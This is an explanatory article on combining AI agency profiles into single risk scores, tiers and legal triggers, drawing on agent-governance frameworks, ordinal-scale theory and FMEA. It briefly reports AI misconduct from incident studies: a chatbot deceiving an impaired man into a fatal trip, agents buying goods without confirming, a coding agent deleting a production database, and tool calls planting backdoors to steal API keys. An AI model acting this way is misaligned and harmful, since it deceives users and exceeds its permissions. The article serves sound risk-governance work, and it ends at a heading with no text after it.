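# Turning multidimensional agency profiles of AI systems into a single risk score or legal threshold

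## What an agency profile is and why people want one number from it

An agency profile gives an AI system's level on each of several dimensions of agency, the respects in which one system can be more of an agent than another. For example, a self-driving car and a chatbot differ in how much supervision they need, what they can change in the world, how complex their goals are, and how many kinds of task they can handle. Regulators, security teams and companies often want a single number, a tier, or a yes or no, because they have to decide which system to inspect first, which controls to apply to it, or whether a legal duty applies. The profile does not contain that answer, and deriving one from it requires several choices on which reasonable people differ.

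### The four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent that computer scientists proposed between 1995 and 2024. They drew four properties from these definitions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), graded each from 0 to 5, and called the list of four levels an "agentic profile".

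Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Its scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. At level 3, a system performs most tasks by itself but still needs input on critical decisions from its principal, usually the person or group that directs it. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and its level depends on how much the system can change and how consequential the environment is. A system at level 3 of efficacy might make substantial changes by acting through people, or small changes by acting directly on the physical world.

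Goal complexity concerns the kind of goal a system can pursue. At level 4, a system breaks a goal into many subgoals, some of them hard in their own right, and has to balance and sequence them. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. At level 2, a system has mastered a family of closely related tasks, such as board games, and at level 5 it could do every kind of cognitive task that humans do. All these levels are ordinal, so they can be used to rank two systems but not to measure how far apart they are.

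Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worked out the profiles of four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, gets a 3 for autonomy because it picks its moves without oversight, although people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. It gets only a 1 for efficacy because it acts only on a simulated Go board. ChatGPT-3.5, a stand-alone chatbot, waits for prompts and can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, but it handles translation, advice, code and much else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a language model, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded it with tools such as browser control switched on, so it could carry out longer sequences of actions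 and operate other software directly. The Waymo car drives itself among other road users, where mistakes are hard or impossible to undo, but it does nothing except drive.

These levels are judgments, and some are open to dispute. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for goal complexity, a level that requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that it lacks the reasoning to do this once goals become complex enough, so a stricter grader might give it a 2. They also describe their efficacy levels as heuristics and call for further work on measurable indices. The four profiles show how systems can differ, but they are no guide to what current AI can do, because AlphaGo dates from the 2010s and newer models have long since overtaken both language models.

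A profile also describes a deployed system, not the model underneath. Adding tools, memory or better reasoning to the same base model can shift several levels at once, as can putting it into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Without its browser and access to other software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would presumably drop to ChatGPT-3.5's level of efficacy.

Autonomy is especially easy to change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats it as a design decision separate from capability, and shows how a developer could run the same agent at any of five levels, from a tool that the user operates to a process that the user only observes. An agent can therefore combine high autonomy with low capability. The essay's example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run all day unsupervised. The World Economic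 Forum (2025) also treats autonomy and authority as design choices, and contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority, with a personal assistant that can reach sensitive data on many platforms.

There is no agreed list of dimensions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), a paper on testing agents for government work, uses the same four as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five, including learning and temporal coherence, which are not separate dimensions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses twelve, including how sensitive the system's data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. Reducing many levels to one answer is the same problem in each case, and it gets harder as the list grows.

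### A ranking, a tier or a legal trigger

Security teams don't have time to deal with every problem, so they mostly want a ranking to help them decide what to deal with first. In March 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published version 0.8 of a scoring system for the risks of AI agents. It intends the scores to help organisations prioritise their responses and decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or discontinue it.

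Companies that deploy agents, and their risk officers, more often want a tier, meaning one of a few ordered classes, each with its own duties or controls. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a starting point. It lists factors that affect the likelihood or impact of harm, such as autonomy, task complexity, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions. It gives no weights or formula, so each company has to decide how to combine the factors.

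Dayos, an automation firm in one of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of IT support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Under the resulting tiers, the agent handles about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent makes a diagnosis and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10 percent, which includes security changes. This procedure determines the agent's autonomy, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile takes autonomy as an input. If a company used a profile to choose its controls, and one of those controls changed the agent's autonomy, the company would have to draw up the profile again.

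Public bodies want grades as well. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes one appendix on grading AI safety risks and another on managing the risks of agents. A grade with legal force becomes a trigger, a condition that decides whether a duty applies. Legislators need triggers so that developers, and later courts, can determine whether a statute covers a given system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect this need with risk-proportionate regulation, the approach of the EU AI Act, in which safeguards increase with the expected risk. They point out that this approach assumes regulators can adequately sort systems by risk.

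An agency profile gives a system's level on each of four dimensions. With six levels per dimension, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible profiles. A company with three packages of controls has to assign each profile to a package, and a legislator has to decide which profiles bring a system under the law. The profiles alone don't determine either choice, or even show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more agentic than a Waymo car, since the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy but Claude is higher on generality.

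### How far the profile goes by itself

Some comparisons need no further judgment. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Four systems make six pairs:

| Pair | Higher on autonomy | Higher on efficacy | Higher on goal complexity | Higher on generality | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude | Claude | Claude | equal | Claude dominates |
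| Claude, AlphaGo | equal | Claude | Claude | Claude | Claude dominates |
| Waymo, AlphaGo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo dominates |
| Waymo, Claude | Waymo | Waymo | equal | Claude | neither |
| Waymo, ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | ChatGPT-3.5 | neither |
| AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | neither |

Dominance orders three of the six pairs. Of the 24 ways to rank the four systems without ties, only five respect all three relations. Across those five, either Claude or Waymo can come first, and either AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5 can come last. Waymo can even fall to third, behind ChatGPT-3.5, if generality matters enough. Choosing one of the five requires a further judgment about which dimensions matter more.

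Changing a single level can also change the number of pairs in which neither system dominates the other. If a grader gave Waymo a 3 for generality instead of a 2, Waymo would dominate both Claude and ChatGPT-3.5, and only one such pair would remain. Lowering ChatGPT-3.5's goal complexity to 2 would not change the count.

Three out of six is a high share. For two profiles drawn at random, with all 1,296 equally likely, the chance that the first is at least as high as the second is 21/36 on any given dimension and (21/36)^4, or about 0.116, on all four. Counting both directions and leaving out identical profiles, dominance orders about 23 percent of pairs. For the twelve dimensions of Liu and colleagues, with three levels each, the same calculation gives about 1.5 percent. The true shares are probably larger, because real systems are not random draws and a system that is high on one dimension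 may well tend to be high on others. Still, each dimension added to make a profile more informative also tends to leave more pairs without an order.

There is a further limit. Dominance orders systems by agency, and it orders them by risk only if more agency never means less risk.

### Scores, thresholds and tiers

Turning a profile into one result requires a further judgment, which takes the form of a formula or procedure called an aggregation rule. A numerical result is called a score, or index. A threshold is a score at which the treatment of the system changes, and one or more thresholds divide the range of scores into tiers.

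*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), for example, grades financial AI systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how far the damage would spread) and the rate at which the system's policy changes. The score is a weighted sum of the four levels, with weights that each institution chooses and that add up to one. A score of 2.5 or more makes a set of controls mandatory. The paper gives a trading agent that keeps learning while it trades a 3 for autonomy, 2 to 3 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 3 for policy change. With equal weights, its score is 2.5 or 2.75, so the controls apply either way. An automated content pipeline gets 2 to 3 for autonomy, 3 for reversibility, 1 to 2 for blast radius and 2 for policy change. With equal weights, it scores between 2.0 and 2.5, and reaches the threshold only if the assessor picks the higher level for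 both autonomy and blast radius.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each agent a score of up to 38, based on its impact, autonomy and access to tools. Agents that score at least 75 percent of the maximum (28.5) go into tier 1, those that score at least 40 percent (15.2) go into tier 2, and the rest go into tier 3. Tier 1 is the most dangerous class here but the least dangerous in Liu and colleagues' scheme, so a tier number means little to anyone who does not know the rule behind it.

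Aggregation rules differ most in whether they allow trade-offs. A compensatory rule lets a low level on one dimension offset a high level on another. The simplest such rule adds up the levels, which gives Waymo 14 and Claude 13 because Waymo's lead on autonomy and efficacy outweighs its narrower range. A non-compensatory rule doesn't allow this. For example, taking the highest level gives Waymo and Claude a 4 each and the other two systems a 3 each, whatever their remaining levels are.

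It is not always obvious which kind of rule a scheme contains. Liu and colleagues score systems on twelve dimensions and put a system in their high-risk tier if any dimension scores a 3. They say that they also use an average to separate medium risk from low, but the low tier requires a 1 on every dimension, and a single 2 is enough for the medium tier. The average therefore never changes the result.

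Whoever builds a rule has to make the choices in order, because later ones depend on earlier ones. The builder first decides what the number should measure, then works out what arithmetic ordinal levels allow. Next come the weights, whether to add or multiply, and whether one extreme level should override the rest. A cut-off makes sense once there is a score. Legislators then have to word the cut-off so that a court can apply it, or name several criteria and leave the decision to an authority. They also have to expect firms to adjust their products to stay on the favourable side. The last decision is how much of the original profile to publish next to the number.

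## Deciding what the score should measure

A score could measure how agentic a system is, how much harm to expect from it, or how much oversight it needs. People often call all three "risk", but a system can be high on one and low on another, so the score's designer has to pick one before choosing a formula.

A score that measures agency can be calculated from the profile alone. Expected harm is the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by how bad it would be, and both depend on facts that the profile covers only roughly or not at all, such as how many people use the system and whether anyone is trying to attack it. The oversight a system needs depends on expected harm and on whether oversight would help. If an agent drafts letters, a reviewer will catch most of its mistakes when they are frequent and obvious, but may add little when they are rare and hard to spot. In that case,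 it may be better to restrict what the agent can do.

Documented failures show that greater agency does not always mean greater harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases and graded 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a user took part at each step, and 242 as high. In one low-autonomy case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. The high-autonomy cases include one in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without checking first.

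Software security uses separate scores for separate questions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) base score rates how severe a flaw is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC sorts flaws into a few categories to guide the response. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared these schemes on the same flaws and concluded that they are not interchangeable.

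*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, uses an oversight score to determine how much evidence a company needs before it relies on an agent. The score starts from a base of 1 to 10 for what the agent does, with 1 to 3 for retrieving or summarising and 8 to 10 for pursuing goals or adapting by itself. The company multiplies the base by up to 1.5 if the agent's actions are hard to reverse, by up to 1.5 again if its workings are opaque, and by a further factor for risk to patients. Before that last factor, an opaque retrieval agent whose effects are hard to reverse can score 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75. A transparent agent that carries out easily reversible actions itself scores 7, almost the same despite being much more autonomous. *VITAL* also recommends minimum classes for uses close to patients, because low autonomy or heavy human oversight can make a system look safer than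 it is.

### Anthropic's study of risk and autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which customers build on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool by a model, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the ratings in each. Risk defined this way mostly reflects how bad a failure would be rather than how likely it is, so it is closer to a CVSS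 score than to expected harm.

| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks on system health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting disguised backdoors to steal API keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

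An agent that checks whether a system is running works almost entirely by itself, but not much can go wrong. Agents that retrieve medical records or move chemicals mostly follow instructions, but a mistake could expose private data or injure someone. If a company added each agent's ratings for independence and potential harm, the system-checking agent would score 9.1, above the agents that move chemicals (7.7) and retrieve records (7.6). That ranking would be a poor guide for an inspector trying to prevent harm.

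Anthropic picked these clusters as examples of the extremes, so they can't show how closely risk and autonomy are correlated in general. Across all the clusters, autonomy varied much more than risk. Most clusters were low in risk, and only a few were high on both.

In the study, Claude also judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Whether 67% is too low depends on what those tasks could damage, which a level for goal complexity doesn't measure.

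The ratings are fairly rough. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, though they validated Claude's ratings against internal data where they could. They found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. They also gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level, and treat the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives some idea of how well models make such judgments. Five models judged whether an agent's action was safe, and their most common verdict matched the human label in 66 of 84 cases (78.6%).

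The sample contains single calls instead of whole sessions, so the researchers could not see whether a series of harmless-looking calls might be harmful together. Agents that make many calls also count for more. All the calls went to one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were for software engineering. Some of the most alarming calls were probably not real. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests, and it could not tell whether the trades went through.

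Anthropic also warns that its averages can obscure the extremes. If 99 calls in a cluster have a risk of 1 and one call has a risk of 10, the average is 1.09, about the same as for the health checks. The results also leave out clusters with too few calls or customers.

### What to score: a model, a deployment or an action

Anthropic scored single calls partly because it had no reliable way to link them into sessions. Other schemes score a model, a system built on it, one deployment of that system, or a vulnerability.

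A model is a convenient unit for a regulator, since there are few of them and each has an identifiable developer. But autonomy also depends on the deployment, and a score for the model alone would have missed most of the variation in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The 99.9th percentile of the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, without sharp jumps when new models came out.

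Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a user's options after a failure depend on how far the agent goes by itself before the user is next involved. In one of their cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A user who had to approve each command might have prevented this, even with the same model.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the model. This avoids the cost and danger of running the agent, but the code may not show which permissions a customer will grant the agent. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) rate one released version of an agent on how well its developers have built in safeguards, such as limits on how long it can run.

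Security teams often score vulnerabilities instead, because those are what they can fix. OWASP's scoring system, AIVSS, takes this approach, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used it to rate threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents. But an agent can do harm without any attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents and similar systems. No adversary had triggered the failures in 92 of them, and in 87 of those 92, someone suffered a real consequence.

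Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions in context. An assessor, usually a language model, gives the action a risk from 0 to 1 on each relevant dimension, such as consent or privacy, in each context that applies, such as an untrusted website. The score is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ_d u_d Σ_c p_(c|d) s_(c,d)

Here s_(c,d) is the risk on dimension d in context c, p_(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension. Dividing by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, needs some safeguard if it is from 30 to 60, and must refer the action to a human if it is above 60.

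In the worked example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form containing personal data to an untrusted site on behalf of an unverified user. This case scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility (higher means harder to undo), and 58 overall. The agent must therefore confirm the email address and verify the user before submitting the form.

Satta Chiris and Mishra don't give the weights, or the scores for the other two dimensions, privacy and cascading impact. If all five dimensions had equal weight, those two scores would add up to about 0.83. The table uses that assumption to compare the original case with two invented variations:

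| | Original case | User requested the account, which is easy to delete | Form also asks for a passport scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Autonomy | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Reversibility | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Privacy and cascading impact, added | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.40 |
| Score | 58 | 27 | 69 |
| Result | confirm and verify | go ahead | refer to a human |

The model and the agent are the same in all three columns, so no single score for either of them could produce all three results. The action is the natural unit to score when deciding whether an agent may take its next step. It works less well for deciding whether to buy or license the agent, because nobody knows in advance every action it will take. An agent could also do something harmful in many small steps that each score below 30.

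### Checking the score against outcomes

If a score is supposed to predict harm, systems with higher scores should cause more of it under the same controls. One could test this against incidents or expert rankings, or in controlled experiments.

Incident records involve real harm more often when the AI agent is more autonomous, but Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. They sorted 336 records of actions by generative AI agents into four levels of autonomy. Someone suffered real harm in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, research demonstrations and flaws that researchers had disclosed responsibly, which rarely involve actual harm, made up 76 of the 83 records for assistants and only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When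 Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level had the same mix of records, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, although some of the groups were too small for a precise adjustment.

A deeper problem is that nobody counts the agents that run without incident. Ten failures among a thousand agents would be alarming, while ten among ten million might not be, but the registry would contain ten records in both cases. Kumar and colleagues therefore say the registry can't support scores for deployment risk.

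Software security offers a model for a better test, because its scores can be checked against a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Ties at the Top* (2026) compares how well two of these scores, CVSS and EPSS, identify flaws that enter the catalogue later, excluding those already listed when the selection is made. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 275 catalogued flaws, or 22.4%, had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known.

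Expert opinion is easier to get. Naik and colleagues describe a 2025 framework called CLEAR, which combines an agent's cost, speed, efficacy, assurance and reliability into one number. That number correlated at 0.83 with 15 professionals' judgments of how ready the agents were for deployment, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. But readiness is not the same as safety, and experts can share the blind spots of whoever designed the score. Agreement between assessors is even weaker evidence, since they could all be wrong in the same way, but a score that lacks it is unlikely to predict anything. Naik and colleagues had language models rate 30 agents a second time from the same evidence, and 27 of the ratings did not change. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 ratings stayed the same.

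*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) reports a method that missed 3.93% of risky cases on the AgentDojo benchmark and wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless ones. Its usefulness in practice depends on how common risky actions are. If 1% of 10,000 actions were risky and the error rates stayed the same, the method would catch 96 of the 100 risky actions but also flag about 3,630 harmless ones, so fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct.

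Whether a score looks valid or useless can also depend on the benchmark used to test it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability*, ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge records of other agents' actions.

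Nobody appears to have checked any agent-risk score from 2025 or 2026 against harm in real deployments. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer a worked case, *Recursive Governance* applies its score to a simulated inventory of 17 agents, and Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated their levels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the same gap across AI risk models generally. It points out that a model can't be shown to be valid without outcomes to test it on, but that people build these models so they don't have to wait for the outcomes.

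Companies could make such a check possible by recording each agent's score before deployment, how often it runs once deployed, and what goes wrong. They would also have to record the controls on each agent, because controls applied to high-scoring agents can make an accurate score look wrong. Suppose that, without controls, high-scoring agents would cause ten incidents per 10,000 runs and low-scoring agents would cause two. If a company puts controls only on the high-scoring agents, and those controls prevent nine in ten incidents, the high-scoring agents will cause one incident per 10,000 runs and appear safer than the low-scoring ones.

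## What arithmetic ordinal levels allow

The levels in an agency profile are ordinal, so a 4 for autonomy means more autonomy than a 3, but not by any defined amount. Adding, averaging and multiplying all treat the gaps between levels as if their sizes were known. Some of the resulting rankings reflect real differences between systems, while others depend only on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels. A simple test can distinguish the two.

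### Four types of scale

The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated this for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

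| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are the same | swapping any label for another unused one | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | also which has more | any relabelling that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | also how large the differences are | multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | temperature in Celsius |
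| Ratio | also how many times more | multiplying by a positive constant | length |

An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, lets us compare differences but not ratios. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because 68 is not twice 50. An ordinal scale gives only the order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but diamond could be far harder than corundum while corundum is only slightly harder than topaz.

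Stevens held that a statistic should be invariant under the changes its scale permits. The median meets this criterion for ordinal data, because the middle item stays in the middle however the scale is stretched, as long as the order is kept. The mean requires at least an interval scale. The same criterion applies to rankings of AI systems, so if the levels are ordinal, a conclusion must hold under any relabelling that keeps their order.

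### Relabelling Claude and Waymo

With Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds up to 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 13 and the Waymo car to 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14. Suppose someone relabels the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7. The order is the same, and each system still fits the same description as before. But Claude's 3 for generality is now a 5, and the ranking changes:

| System | Original sum | Sum after relabelling generality |
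|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 14 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 13 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 12 |
| AlphaGo | 7 | 7 |

The new labels are no stranger than the old ones. Level 2 of generality covers closely related tasks, such as several board games, and level 3 covers domains that require different cognitive abilities. One could reasonably consider the step from level 2 to level 3 three times as large as the step from one game to several.

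The sum still fails when all four dimensions are relabelled in the same way, because Claude then leads Waymo by 5 + 5 + 6 + 5 = 21 to 6 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 20. Averages fail too, since they are sums divided by four. Products also fail, since Waymo leads by 128 to 108 with the original labels but Claude leads by 180 to 128 when generality alone is relabelled.

A sum ranks one profile above another under every order-preserving renumbering of the levels only if the first profile dominates the second, meaning that it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If the profiles differ and the first doesn't dominate, the second is higher on some dimension, and widening the numerical gap between their levels on that dimension can give the second the larger sum. A ranking by sum therefore depends on the numbering for every pair that dominance leaves unordered, which is most pairs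 of randomly drawn profiles.

Ranking systems by their highest level involves no addition, but it assumes that a 4 means the same on every dimension. The ranking stays the same if every dimension gets the same new labels, but it can change if each dimension is relabelled separately. Waymo's highest level is 4 and ChatGPT-3.5's is 3, but after the change to generality ChatGPT-3.5 has a 5 and ranks above Waymo. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a 4 for autonomy means doing all tasks alone in certain circumstances, which a self-driving car achieves, while a 4 for generality means operating successfully in most domains of human thought. It is hard to see how these are equal amounts. The median of one system's four levels has the same problem, but the median autonomy level of a company's agents does not, because it uses only one scale.

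Relabelling the levels without changing their order doesn't affect dominance, which only compares levels on the same dimension. It also doesn't affect whether a system meets a cut-off set separately for each dimension, such as "autonomy of at least 3", because the cut-off is relabelled along with the level. One can therefore also count how many cut-offs a system reaches, as some measures of poverty do. With cut-offs of 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality and 4 for goal complexity, Claude reaches all four, Waymo three, and ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo one each.

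The count still depends on where the cut-offs are. If those for autonomy and efficacy rise to 4, Claude reaches only two cut-offs, while Waymo still reaches three. But people can use the level descriptions to discuss whether duties should start at level 3 or level 4 of autonomy. The descriptions don't help them choose a numbering convention, because they give no distances between levels.

### The sum inside the efficacy level

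Even a comparison on a single dimension can contain hidden arithmetic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive an agent's efficacy level from a table that combines how much the agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it is. In a mediated environment, for example, the agent affects the real world only through people.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
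| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If one ranks the last three kinds of impact and the environments each from 1 to 3, every entry below the first row equals the impact rank plus the environment rank minus one. For example, an intermediate agent in a physical environment gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. A robot with a few limited actions and a program with almost complete control over a simulation that its operators can reset therefore both get a 3. If the physical environment had rank 4 instead of 3, the robot would get a 4 and the program would stay at 3.

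The efficacy levels of the four example systems don't depend on the assumption that one step of impact is worth one step of environment. AlphaGo is constrained and simulated, ChatGPT-3.5 constrained and mediated, Claude intermediate and mostly mediated, and Waymo intermediate and physical. Each is at least as high as the one before on both impact and environment. For other systems, though, a difference in efficacy could come entirely from that assumption. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say in a note that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses, and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

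Adding ranks sometimes makes sense. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, ranks a hazard by its severity (1 to 3), how often drivers are exposed to it (1 to 4) and how hard it is to control (1 to 3). A total of 10 puts the component in the strictest class, D, while a total of 6 or less requires no special safety class. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes all three scales as logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the underlying quantity. If every step multiplied it by ten, adding the ranks would be shorthand for multiplying the quantities, just as counting zeros turns 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 into 2 + 3 = 5.

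This works only if a step represents about the same factor on every scale, and if people can tell which step applies. Krisper doubts the second condition. Exposure rank 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and rank 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where something that happens eight times a year belongs. The choice matters because moving from class D to class C can halve the development effort. For the efficacy table, the first condition would mean that each step of impact multiplies the potential harm by as much as each step of environment, which nobody appears to have tested.

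### Risk priority numbers

Engineers have argued over the same problem for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and how hard it is to detect in advance. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

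Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), objected that multiplying the ratings treats ranks as quantities. Bowles also criticised the gaps in the resulting scale, the fact that very different failures can get the same number, and the uneven effect of small changes. Raising one rating by one adds 100 to the product when the other two are both 10, but only 1 when they are both 1.

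Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, found that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. Fifteen of the combinations give 360. One is a safety hazard that strikes without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a fairly good chance of being caught at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but can't be detected during design (4 × 9 × 10). If the flaw were slightly more common, rated 10 for occurrence, it would score 400 and take priority over the hazard.

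Multiplying the three ratings puts the clearest cases in the right order, because a failure that is worse on all three always gets a higher product. Wheeler therefore goes too far in concluding that any success with these numbers came from something else. The product is unreliable when one failure is worse in one respect and better in another, and those are the pairs where a team most needs help.

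As an alternative, Wheeler suggests rating each aspect from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings side by side in the order severity, occurrence, detection. A failure with ratings of 5, 2 and 3 becomes 523, and the team works down from the highest code. This passes the relabelling test, since the code only determines which rating is compared first. But it allows no trade-offs. One reader objected that, with more levels, a failure coded 811 would come before one coded 799, although the second is only slightly less severe and much worse in the other two respects. An agency profile would have the same problem. If efficacy comes first, Waymo leads and ChatGPT-3.5 is third. If generality comes first and efficacy second, Claude leads, ChatGPT-3.5 is second and Waymo is third.

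In 2019, the car industry replaced risk priority numbers with "action priority" tables, in a joint handbook from the American trade body AIAG and the German carmakers' association, VDA. Gray (2019), in a set of AIAG slides titled *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, gives the reason for the change, which is that different combinations of ratings can have the same product, such as 80, and the product alone doesn't show which combination produced it. The new table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a high, medium or low priority, with most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. AIAG (2019) presented this as a way to consider the three ratings individually and in combination.

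There was another motive besides arithmetic. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), suppliers to both European and North American carmakers had to use two different sets of rating tables, which caused confusion. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for the same kind of analysis, also introduced action priorities. Practice still differs between industries, according to ReliaMag's *How to Prioritize Failure Modes When the Fix Is Out of Reach*.

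An action priority table passes the relabelling test because it uses the ratings only to look up a cell. Someone still has to judge how to weigh severity against occurrence, but they can do so cell by cell instead of multiplying the ratings. The table can even contain the same results a sum would give, provided there is a reason for them.

A company could make such a table for agency profiles, with 1,296 cells, one for each possible profile. That is not many more than the carmakers' table has. If the company agrees that more agency never means less risk, it would not have to judge every cell separately, because once a profile is in the top class, every profile that dominates it can go there too. With Liu and colleagues' twelve dimensions and three levels, the table would have 531,441 cells, and the company would need a rule to fill it in.

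### Risk matrices

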